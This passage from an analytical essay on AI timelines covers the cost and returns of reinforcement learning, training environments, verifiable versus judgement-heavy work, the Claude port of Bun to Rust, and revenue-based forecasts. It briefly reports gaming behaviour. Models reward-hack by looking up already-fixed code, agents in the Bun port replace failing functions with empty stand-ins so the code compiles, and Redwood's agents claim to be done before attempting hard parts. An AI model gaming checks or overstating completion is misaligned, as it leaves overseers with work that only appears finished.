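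4. The program adjusts the model so that everything it wrote in the successful attempts becomes slightly more likely, and everything it wrote in the failed ones slightly less likely.

In practice, each step covers many tasks. Khatri and colleagues typically used 48 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each, and their longest run had 7,400 steps.

If all 16 attempts get the same score, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model sometimes solves. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They heard that customers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

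The method also gives every action in an attempt the same credit. An agent might take 199 sensible actions and ruin the ledger with the 200th, and training would then discourage all 200. These errors average out over many attempts, because sensible actions appear more often in successful attempts. But the more actions an attempt contains, the more attempts it takes to distinguish the actions that mattered.

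### Why length makes RL expensive

If the amount of text an agent writes grows in proportion to the time a task takes a human, a 100-hour task yields about a hundredth as many scored attempts per unit of computation as a one-hour task. The computation needed for 64 attempts at each of 100 one-hour tasks would be enough for 64 attempts at a single 100-hour task.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize's founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), estimated the computing cost of training on a task. They expected an attempt at a typical task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, each attempt would cost $7.50. A training run with 64 attempts at the task would cost $480, and five such runs would cost $2,400. The founders used the customer price because a developer could have sold the same computation. Others put the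 cost of a long attempt at a dollar or less.

The same method gives a rough cost estimate for much longer tasks. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. At that rate, an attempt at a 100-hour task would take 67 million tokens and cost about $1,000, and a group of 64 attempts would cost $64,000.

Long attempts also slow training. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would need 20 hours for a task that takes a person 100 hours. Training for 200 steps would then take 167 days if every step had to wait for the attempts to finish. Khatri and colleagues avoided much of this waiting by letting training run up to eight steps ahead of the attempts. Their method would cut the 200 steps to about three weeks, but they tested it only on single answers to maths and coding problems.

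Longer tasks may require more computation without stopping progress. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Hilton and colleagues, who found that the length of a task changes the coefficient but not the exponent of the relation between computation and performance. If so, a longer task multiplies the computation needed to reach a given level, but the same percentage increase in computation helps as much as it does on a short task. The result may not hold for today's agents, which are very different from the systems of 2023.

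Developers have also found ways to waste fewer long attempts. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes using RL to train research agents that made more than 75 tool requests per attempt. With the usual method, the agents made poor use of long attempts at first, and later stopped trying different approaches, so their progress stalled. The team got better results by first having the model learn from another model, then lengthening the attempts in stages, and intervening whenever the agents' approaches became too similar. A week of work would still need far more than 75 requests.

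### How much an agent can learn from each attempt

Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that long tasks make RL extremely inefficient. By his count, a model in pretraining can learn at most 16 bits of information from each token, and about three once it can predict most of the text. In RL, it can learn at most one bit from an attempt that is graded only as a pass or fail. If the attempt is a million tokens long, RL provides roughly a millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

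The amount depends on the model's success rate p:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail score carries an average of one bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.14 bits at a 2% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%. This makes it hard to train an agent that is already fairly reliable to be more so. If training compares 16 attempts at the same task, a model with a 99% success rate passes all 16 in 85% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups because every attempt has the same score. Long tasks partly solve this problem. If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step fails half of all 69-step tasks, which gives it many more failures to learn from.

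Developers can get more than one bit from an attempt by rewarding partial success. If a grader scored a bookkeeping task separately on 14 criteria, as APEX-Accounting does, each attempt could provide up to 14 bits. That is still very little compared with pretraining, and Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. But partial scores also show which part of the work went wrong, and a count of bits doesn't capture that.

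Another way around the problem is to split a long job into short tasks and score each one. A hundred one-hour tasks take as much working time as one 100-hour attempt but give a hundred scores instead of one. This works for posting invoices and matching bank records. But it doesn't teach an agent to remember in week four that the landlord refunded a deposit in week one, because no one-hour task covers both weeks.

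Training on short tasks could also improve performance on long ones indirectly. Sinha and colleagues found that models trained with RL to reason no longer became more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes, which helps on tasks of any length. But training only on short answers seems to leave some of a model's ability unused. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum length of an answer from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, their model learned more slowly at first but eventually performed better.

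Ord gives reasons not to take the ratio of a million literally. It compares upper limits on how much models can learn, not how much they actually learn. Much of the information in pretraining is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website, while whether a task succeeded nearly always matters. He seems right that models learn slowly from RL on long tasks for the compute it uses, but we can't tell from his argument how slowly.

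### Measured returns to RL

Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses measured results. He compares two charts OpenAI published of mathematics competition scores for o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. A later chart that included o3 shows a similar rate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

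Each generation of GPT models used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Ord estimates that it would take about a million times as much RL to match the improvement between generations. For xAI's Grok 4, he calculates that this would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in reply that these charts are weak evidence, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis and the slopes are based on a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Better methods can make a large difference. As computation increased, performance improved more than twice as fast with the method Khatri and colleagues recommend as with a standard one.

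Epoch also disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about five million that December, at a third of the cost. Epoch adds that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the smaller, cheaper models, which tend to be more brittle. Still, if an attempt at a 100-hour task costs $1,000 today, at this rate it would cost $100 to $200 in a year.

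### Does performance level off?

Khatri and colleagues measured RL's returns in much more detail than OpenAI's charts allow, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They fitted this curve to a model's success rate R on maths problems it had not trained on:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent on RL, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. In one of the team's comparisons, B was about 2 for their recommended method. With that value, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so getting from 90% to 99% more than triples the computation.

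The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and the success rate stayed close to the curve's prediction up to 100,000 chip-hours. In a comparison of methods, the team's method had a fitted ceiling of 61%, and three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of two percentage points.

Performance on one set of problems levels off with more RL, but developers can raise the ceiling. In one test, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger models, longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. The ceiling for one model on one set of problems is therefore weak evidence of how far RL can go in general.

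Other runs haven't reached a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics alone and another on mathematics and code. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run: the curve described above and a log-linear curve, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. When the team continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, the mathematics-only model kept closer to the log-linear curve, while the other levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.

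Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear gains on the tasks used in training and smooth gains on other tasks. Meta also listed long-horizon agentic systems as an area where the model still had gaps.

None of these curves covers work over days. Khatri and colleagues left tasks with many rounds of tool use to future research. Even with log-linear growth, steady improvement requires computation to keep multiplying.

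### Was the faster growth a one-off gain?

Developers could at first scale up RL quickly because they had used so little computation on it. If a developer uses 1% as much computation on RL as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. This suggests that the faster growth of task horizons since 2024 was a one-off gain.

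Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, estimated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, as it had between OpenAI's releases of o1 and o3, it would match the compute of the largest training runs within a year or so. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Measured in powers of ten, its growth would fall by 80%, from three a year to 0.6.

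How much further developers could scale up RL depended on how much computation they already used for it, and outsiders had little information about that. Epoch estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% as much computation as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give a figure of 3.75% for a related model, R1-Zero. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%, but it had first been trained on R1's answers. In July 2025, xAI suggested that RL for Grok 4 used about as much computation as pretraining. Ord concluded that October that other companies could manage perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL computation.

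For a while, METR's 80% horizons seemed to show the slowdown. On the original suite, they rose from 20 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling time of about 16 months. A forecaster who analysed METR's data early in 2026 expected the 50% horizon to return to its old doubling time of seven months by the end of the year.

Forecasts that expected a slowdown by now were too pessimistic. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months. The 80% time horizon rose from 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the newer suite to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, released five months later. Both figures are noisy, and a slowdown in the past few months might not show yet.

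The arithmetic behind the forecasts of a slowdown still seems right, since no company can scale up RL tenfold every four months for long. Their weaker assumption was that time horizons would grow more slowly once RL scaling slowed. Epoch had warned that models might keep improving quickly if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains. Pretraining has improved as well. Meta says that a nine-month overhaul let it match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI.

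Another possibility is that RL spending had more room to grow than outsiders thought, in which case the slowdown has only been delayed. Developers could settle this by publishing how much they spend on RL, but most keep the figure secret.

### What training environments contain and cost

More computation for RL is of little use without tasks to train on. Each task takes place in an environment, which contains the tools an agent can use and whatever responds to them, such as files, a database or a simulated website. The task adds an instruction and a grader. In an example from Barber and Denain, the environment is a copy of Excel, the instruction is to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the agent's table with a correct one. The same copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

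Suppliers also build copies of Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* describes how they combine these copies into longer jobs. An agent might be writing code when a simulated colleague sends a message asking for a change, which is closer to real work than a task with fixed instructions.

| Item | Typical price reported by Barber and Denain |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
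| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the normal price |

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in a year. That is still much less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

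Training is limited by the difficulty of making good tasks as well as by money. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, the kind of cheating that METR also has to screen for. In a coding task, the model might look up a later version of the software in which a programmer had already fixed the bug. Graders need many rounds of testing to prevent this. One researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to copy websites, and that the copies are too buggy to be useful for training. Finding experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard.

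### Mechanize's case for richer environments

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, argue in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that a lack of varied training environments is holding RL back. They think this is why agents fail as soon as a task differs from their training. They compare today's RL with language models before GPT-3, when developers had to adapt a model to each task separately. GPT-3 was trained on such varied text that it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and they expect RL to produce similarly adaptable agents once models train in thousands of varied environments.

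The founders measure the shortage of training tasks by how long a person would take to do them. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. RL would need a thousand times as much computation to match the largest pretraining runs, and using it in the same way would require about 6,000 years of tasks. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that around 10,000 years are needed, which they compare to the total effort behind a major product such as the game *GTA V*.

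Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 11 million eight-hour tasks. At today's prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, they would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. A large AI company could afford the lower figure, but eight-hour tasks probably cost more than the average task.

The founders propose replication training, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from a detailed description. The original program shows the correct behaviour, so the grader only has to compare the agent's version with it. A large program would take a person months to rebuild, so the agent would have to notice early mistakes and keep working carefully for a long time. The founders concede that good tests are still hard to write and that programmers rarely need exact copies. They also doubt that this training would make agents competent at management or at planning outside software.

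Mechanize also argues against saving money on tasks. If a developer spends $2,400 on computation for each task, a badly made $100 task wastes most of that. In August 2025, Mechanize predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain mostly heard lower prices. Mechanize has a commercial interest because it sells environments, but so do many of Barber and Denain's interviewees.

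### The case for scale

Others expect general agency to come mainly from larger models with more training, and doubt that environments are the bottleneck. They think earlier RL systems rarely failed for lack of tasks. Researchers always had a perfect simulator of Go, but took decades to build a program that could beat the best players. OpenAI's Universe, a 2016 project, failed even though it offered agents a huge range of games and websites.

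The results on model size give this view some support, since larger models got more out of the same RL. The history of RL without pretraining supports Mechanize's view. Ord points out that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. He credits pretraining with most of the breadth of today's models, and expects RL to deepen the skills developers choose to train while doing less for other skills.

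The two views are compatible if a larger model needs fewer environments to learn a general skill. Remote work includes thousands of kinds of jobs, so the size of that reduction is important. None of the experiments described here varied both model size and the number of environments, so they don't show how large it is.

### Evidence of transfer to untrained long tasks

To test convincingly whether skills learned through RL carry over to longer tasks and new occupations, researchers would train a model with RL on tasks of up to a day in some occupations, then give it week-long tasks in an occupation it had never trained on. They would compare it with the same model before RL, let both write the same amount of text, and repeat the test with more RL to see whether performance on the week-long tasks kept improving. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading models because they don't know what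 those models were trained on.

Evidence on whether RL in one subject improves performance in others is mixed. Cheng and colleagues tested two models after RL on the same maths problems. Both had improved at maths, but on many other tasks one had improved while the other had got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved one model's coding but didn't help it on every task. A supplier told Barber and Denain that maths tasks don't transfer as well to other skills.

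Cheng and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of how RL changes which strategies a system chooses. Strategies that succeed in training become more common on similar tasks, and others become rarer. This helps when a new task rewards the same strategies and hurts when the task needs a strategy that training has suppressed. An agent trained only on tasks where nobody answers questions could therefore learn not to ask any, which would be a serious fault in a bookkeeper.

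Transfer from short to long tasks is just as uncertain. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two benchmarks on which agents keep improving a solution over a long period. Models with similar early scores could gain very different amounts later, and high early scores were associated with different capabilities than large later gains. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent that does well in the first hour will do well over a day.

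The best evidence that skill carries over to longer tasks is that METR's trend held when METR added software tasks about a week long. But developers have been buying longer coding tasks for training, so the models may have practised such tasks. They may also have practised for Vending-Bench 2, in which leading models now run a simulated business profitably for a simulated year. In August 2025 the founders of Mechanize wrote that training tasks might include running mock online shops within a few years. If developers already use such tasks, the profits show that RL can teach long tasks, but not that agents can handle long tasks they have never practised.

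## Work that can be checked and work that needs judgement

A programmer can find out within minutes whether new code passes its tests, but a company may need a year to find out whether it hired the right person. Most of the evidence that agents can do long tasks comes from software, where checks are quick. Premise 4 of the argument for short timelines is that this success will carry over to other remote work. The premise is much weaker if agents do well at software mainly because they can check their work.

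### What makes work easy to check

Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can tell whether a piece of work is right. It depends little on how long the work takes. Translating a large program into another programming language takes months, yet tests can check the result in hours. A manager can decide to drop a product in an afternoon, but may not know for years whether that was a mistake.

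Work that is easy to check can still be hard for AI. Programs can score tasks in maths and software, and also tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR (2026) reported that task horizons were similar in maths and software but 40 to 100 times shorter on the screen-based tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly.

Work can also be messy, meaning that its goal is unclear, conditions change along the way, or it depends on other people. Messy work is usually hard to check, because nobody can write a test for what a client wants until the client knows. But the simulated vending business is fairly messy, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and its result is still easy to check because it is an exact bank balance. Other work is hard to check without being messy. A translator of poetry works alone from a fixed text, but readers may never agree on whether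 the translation is good.

Most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's researchers concede, in a passage that Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. METR also says that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, so its suite isn't a random sample of work.

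A person could spend a month on any of the four jobs below, so length alone doesn't distinguish them.

| Job | How to check the result | When the answer comes | Messiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program to another language | Run the old program's tests on the new one | Within hours | Low, because the old program defines the goal |
| Preparing a company's accounts | Compare payments with bank records, and have an accountant review the estimates | Days for payments, months for estimates | Medium, because papers go missing and the owner has to answer questions |
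| Running a hiring round | See how well the new employee does | After a year or so, and never for the rejected candidates | High, because candidates withdraw and managers disagree |
| Choosing a research direction | See whether the research led anywhere | After years | High, because the goal is part of the choice |

Most jobs include both kinds of work. Scheduling the interviews in a hiring round is easy to check, while deciding how a ported program should behave where the original had a bug takes judgement.

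### Why testing and revising can make up for weak judgement

The boldest claims about long software engineering (SWE) tasks are in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research. It estimates that in March 2026 publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. This assumes the AI can spend about as much as a person would cost.

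That is roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, whereas the essay had earlier expected about four times. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or a month and a half of work. The essay estimates that the 90% horizon is far lower, and predicts that it will still be closer to hours or days than to months at the end of 2026.

An agent can find and fix its own mistakes by writing a set of tests before it writes the program, then running them, repairing what fails and running them again. Suppose it is building a calendar and wrongly assumes that every month has 30 days. A test for 31 January fails, and the agent corrects the code. Good judgement would have avoided the mistake, but the agent only needed a test that exposed it and enough skill to make the repair. The tests can be wrong too, so a developer can have several agents write them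 separately, or have the agent keep improving them as it works.

This loop works when small improvements add up and good tests are easy to write and take few resources to run. Some software doesn't meet these conditions. A system that runs on many computers at once, or that is built around a clever algorithm, needs a design that is right as a whole, and small repairs may never produce one.

The loop also violates the assumption in Ord's half-life model that one failure ends the task. An agent that always notices and repairs its mistakes could in principle keep working indefinitely. Redwood Research therefore believes that horizons on these tasks are already growing superexponentially. This is the most direct claim of superexponential growth so far, but it is based on one researcher's impressions of some large projects rather than a series of measurements.

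An easy check helps because developers can use it to train the model and the agent can use it while working. The essay argues that most of the advantage comes from the agent's use. Performance falls a lot when the agent can't easily check its own work, even if a developer can still grade the result. The further drop when the work is hard for anyone to check is much smaller.

On that view, much of accounting belongs with the harder work. An expert can grade the finished books against a list of criteria, but the agent preparing them doesn't see the list and can check only the payments against the bank's records.

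### What the agents produced for Redwood

The essay describes a test of agents on two software projects, each of which would take a person roughly three to 30 years. The researcher spent one to two hours writing guidance on goals, measures and tools, and the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type.

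Twelve months is at most a third of such a project, so the agents did a large amount of useful work but didn't produce finished products. Their code was also low quality. They tended to say they were done before trying anything difficult, and the researcher had to remind them what to prioritise, tell them to keep going and ask them to tidy up. Someone with little knowledge of the project could have spotted many of their mistakes, and the researcher expected large gains from 15 minutes of human advice a day. The essay doesn't name the projects, so outsiders can't inspect the results.

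Agents did much worse on a third task, improving a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well. The results were just as easy to check, but the agents made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. They spent most of their time adjusting details. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and a test that shows an idea has failed doesn't show which one to try next.

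### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger example that is open to inspection. Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting Claude well.

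Many of Bun's bugs came from memory that the program never released or released twice. Zig leaves this to the programmer, while Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so the move also gave the agents an extra automatic check. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents, with up to 64 agents working at a time. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then went through the code to work out when each piece of memory should be released.
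2. He tried the process on three files.
3. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and not the writer's reasoning.
4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents.
5. Agents ran Bun's tests and repaired the failures. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

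The old program and its tests determined most of what the new program should do, which would otherwise have required judgement. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so they worked regardless of the language Bun itself was written in. On one platform, the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks, and nobody deleted or skipped any of them. Few companies have a comparable set of tests for their accounts, let alone for their hiring.

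Sumner himself decided to port everything at once and keep the old structure. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a folder ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished changes. Later, when he asked them to get all parts of the program to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which would have compiled without doing the functions' job. Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

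The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That is about 6,000 hours, so the AI cost under $30 for each hour of engineering it replaced.

Much of the port could be split into separate pieces, whereas each of METR's long tasks is a single piece of work, so the port doesn't demonstrate a task horizon of three working years. The files still had to work together, and agents had to untangle circular dependencies before the program would compile. But no agent had to keep track of the whole project, because the guide, the old code and the list of failing tests recorded what remained to be done. The port is good evidence that agents can complete very large jobs when a person can divide them up and tests expose the mistakes. It provides little evidence about whether they can do a month of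 bookkeeping in which the bookkeeper has to notice for herself that something is wrong.

### What the tests missed

After the port to Rust, Bun passed every test but still had at least 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and that the port broke. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a command was inside a check that Rust leaves out of released versions, so a feature for developers worked in testing but broke for users.

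Another regression came from a temporary value that was not replaced before release. An agent had used 64 where the old code used 2,048, and left a note that a later phase would replace it. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. A careful engineer would have looked for such notes before release, but no test required it.

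Sumner reports that his team has fixed all 19 regressions, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the port since June 2026. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. Nineteen regressions seems a good result for a program of this size, though the count includes only those people have found.

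Tests are also a poor guide to whether code is good enough to keep working with. Redwood Research considers poor taste in software design a major limit on code quality, even when the specification is very clear. It estimates that horizons are two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, and expects them to be about 20 times longer on easily checked tasks than on METR's. Together, these estimates suggest that the same model's horizon could be 40 to 60 times longer on the most checkable software than on a software company's ordinary work. These are rough guesses, but a gap anywhere near that size would explain how one person can watch agents do a year's work while another finds them unreliable after a few hours. Some coding work is also hard for agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring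 training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

### METR's judgement tasks

The judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) are relevant to automating AI research, and no program can score them. Newsroom America describes two of them.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is close to what METR's researchers do themselves, and the researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing, at a difficulty that separates strong models from weak ones, and without an easy way to cheat. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

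Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The two statements are consistent only if a design can barely meet the standard and still be one that METR would not want to use. Either way, models have improved at this task within a year but are still not good at it.

In the other task, models had to recognise good work instead of producing it. They scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This skill matters beyond philosophy, because an agent that can't tell a good argument from a bad one can't improve its own. Redwood's researcher met the same problem when automating research projects, where the biggest obstacle was that agents made poor choices or thought something was good when it wasn't.

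Neither result gives a growth rate. The labels aren't evenly spaced, so a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be a small improvement or a large one. The scores for evaluation design also reflect what one organisation's staff find useful. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Does judgement follow the same curve?

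Some people conclude from results like these that agents' judgement is behind their coding but improving in the same way, so agents will be able to run hiring rounds a year or two after they can port programs. Others conclude that RL improves only what developers can score, so agents' judgement may stay poor however good they become at coding.

The progress on evaluation design supports the first conclusion, because the newest models would be as far below the bar as last year's if judgement had stood still while coding improved. But it doesn't show that judgement is improving as fast as coding, and much of the evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR similarly notes that the index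 behind the doubled pace at Anthropic covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks with mechanical scoring select for clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

Redwood Research takes a position between the two. It describes AI's judgement as "quite bad" in many domains and improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. Its tentative explanation is that good judgement comes from either RL in the same domain or pretraining, and that pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

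If the horizon on checkable software doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on judgement work grows two to three times more slowly, the horizon on judgement work doubles every seven to 11 months. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working month requires two doublings, which would take about seven months for checkable software and 14 to 22 months for judgement work. Judgement work also starts from a shorter horizon, so the gap would widen every year even though both horizons keep growing. But nobody has measured a horizon for judgement work, and the essay predicts unusually fast progress in pretraining in 2026, which would narrow the gap.

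### Training on work that no test can score

Developers can attach a score to anything, so the claim that RL improves only what they can score rules nothing out if taken literally. The important question is whether a higher score means better work. Developers have three substitutes for a test, and each suits some jobs better than others.

Developers can use a second model as the grader. This works well when the grader can point to a specific fault. In the Bun port, a reviewing agent found that some new code would release memory while another component was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer could identify the faulty line and explain what would go wrong. The fault in a weak philosophical argument or a pointless evaluation often can't be traced to one line. If models score arguments worse than people do, an agent trained on their scores will learn some of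 their mistakes, and it may also learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. This obstacle should shrink, but only as fast as models' judgement improves.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an expert writes for a task, bring human judgement into the grading. They suit accounts, where professional standards already specify much of what a correct answer contains. They suit hiring less well, because an agent could meet criteria such as asking every candidate the same questions and mentioning each reference in its report, and still recommend the wrong person. To write a rubric for choosing a research direction, an expert would first have to do most of the work of choosing one. RL with rubrics can therefore be used for a good deal of professional work, but an expert has to spend time writing criteria for each new kind of task.

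The last option is to wait for the real outcome. A year after a hiring round, the company knows how the new employee turned out. But RL usually compares many attempts at the same task, and a company can't fill one post 16 times and wait a year to compare the results. It could train a model on its past hires instead, but it wouldn't know how the rejected candidates would have done. Luck also affects how each hire turns out, so the model would need many cases. Learning from outcomes should work best for decisions that companies make thousands of times and can evaluate within weeks, such as which customers to call. It should work worst for research directions, where a laboratory may make a handful of big choices in a decade.

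These limits weaken premise 4 without refuting it. Agents will probably spread through accounting faster than through hiring, and through the routine parts of each job before the rest. The limits would matter much more if general judgement never carried over from one domain to another. Redwood's researcher thinks it currently doesn't carry over very well.

### How much judgement AI research needs

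Forecasters with short timelines can reply that agents don't need good judgement everywhere, because automated AI research would produce systems that have it. This reply depends on how much judgement the research itself takes. Redwood Research says little of this research is easily checked software work. Most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments to check a result or taste in choosing an idea, setting up the experiment and interpreting the results. If agents became extremely good only at checkable software work, companies would speed up moderately and then hit another bottleneck.

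The essay still raises its estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%. One reason is that much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, so AI agents that are very fast engineers with mediocre research taste would speed it up a lot. People would still have to provide the ideas, but agents could do months of work on each one without help.

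AI agents seem furthest from matching the best human researchers at using experiments that need a lot of computing power. An agent can run a small test a thousand times and learn from every failure, but when a single experiment takes a large share of a company's computing power, somebody has to pick the right one in advance. According to the essay, AI is at least several years from matching top experts at this at the current rate of progress.

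## The case for decades from revenue and computing power

Ege Erdil's April 2025 essay gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. His forecast is based mostly on AI revenue and computing power, and doesn't depend on how much judgement agents have. He measures progress by AI revenue, which would put full automation about eight years away if its growth continued, but he expects that growth to slow, as it usually does in young industries. He also thinks agents will at first need at least as much computing power as the people they replace, and that the world is far from having it. He doubts that automated AI research will provide a shortcut. He still gives a 30% chance of full automation within ten years, to cover the case in which revenue growth hardly slows.

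### What AI would earn if it did all remote work

Erdil chose to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because it publishes accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as to AI developers. In April 2025 he could not extrapolate a benchmark of how much remote work AI could do instead, because none existed. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) began to track this six months later. Extending the trend in the share of US income that goes to workers would have put automation a century or more away. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters have shorter timelines, has since started using revenue too, as one of its three anchors.

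Erdil then needed to know what revenue would correspond to full automation. He used the wages that employers now pay for remote work:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That makes $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
3. Remote jobs account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

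The result is plausible as a measure of wages. Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded, puts the world's total wages at around $60 trillion on its website, according to Fortune, so remote work would make up a third of that.

AI may earn less than that, because competition between AI companies would probably push the price of the work well below what people were paid for it. If AI did all remote work at a tenth of today's wages, it would bring in $2 trillion a year, and anyone using $20 trillion as the threshold would wrongly conclude that AI could not yet do all remote work. Revenue can also overstate how much of today's remote work AI has taken over, because AI can earn money from work that nobody was paid to do before.

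### Extending Nvidia's revenue

By Erdil's figures, the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. His target is 200 times that amount, which would take 7.6 doublings. If revenue doubles every year, it would reach that target in seven to eight years.

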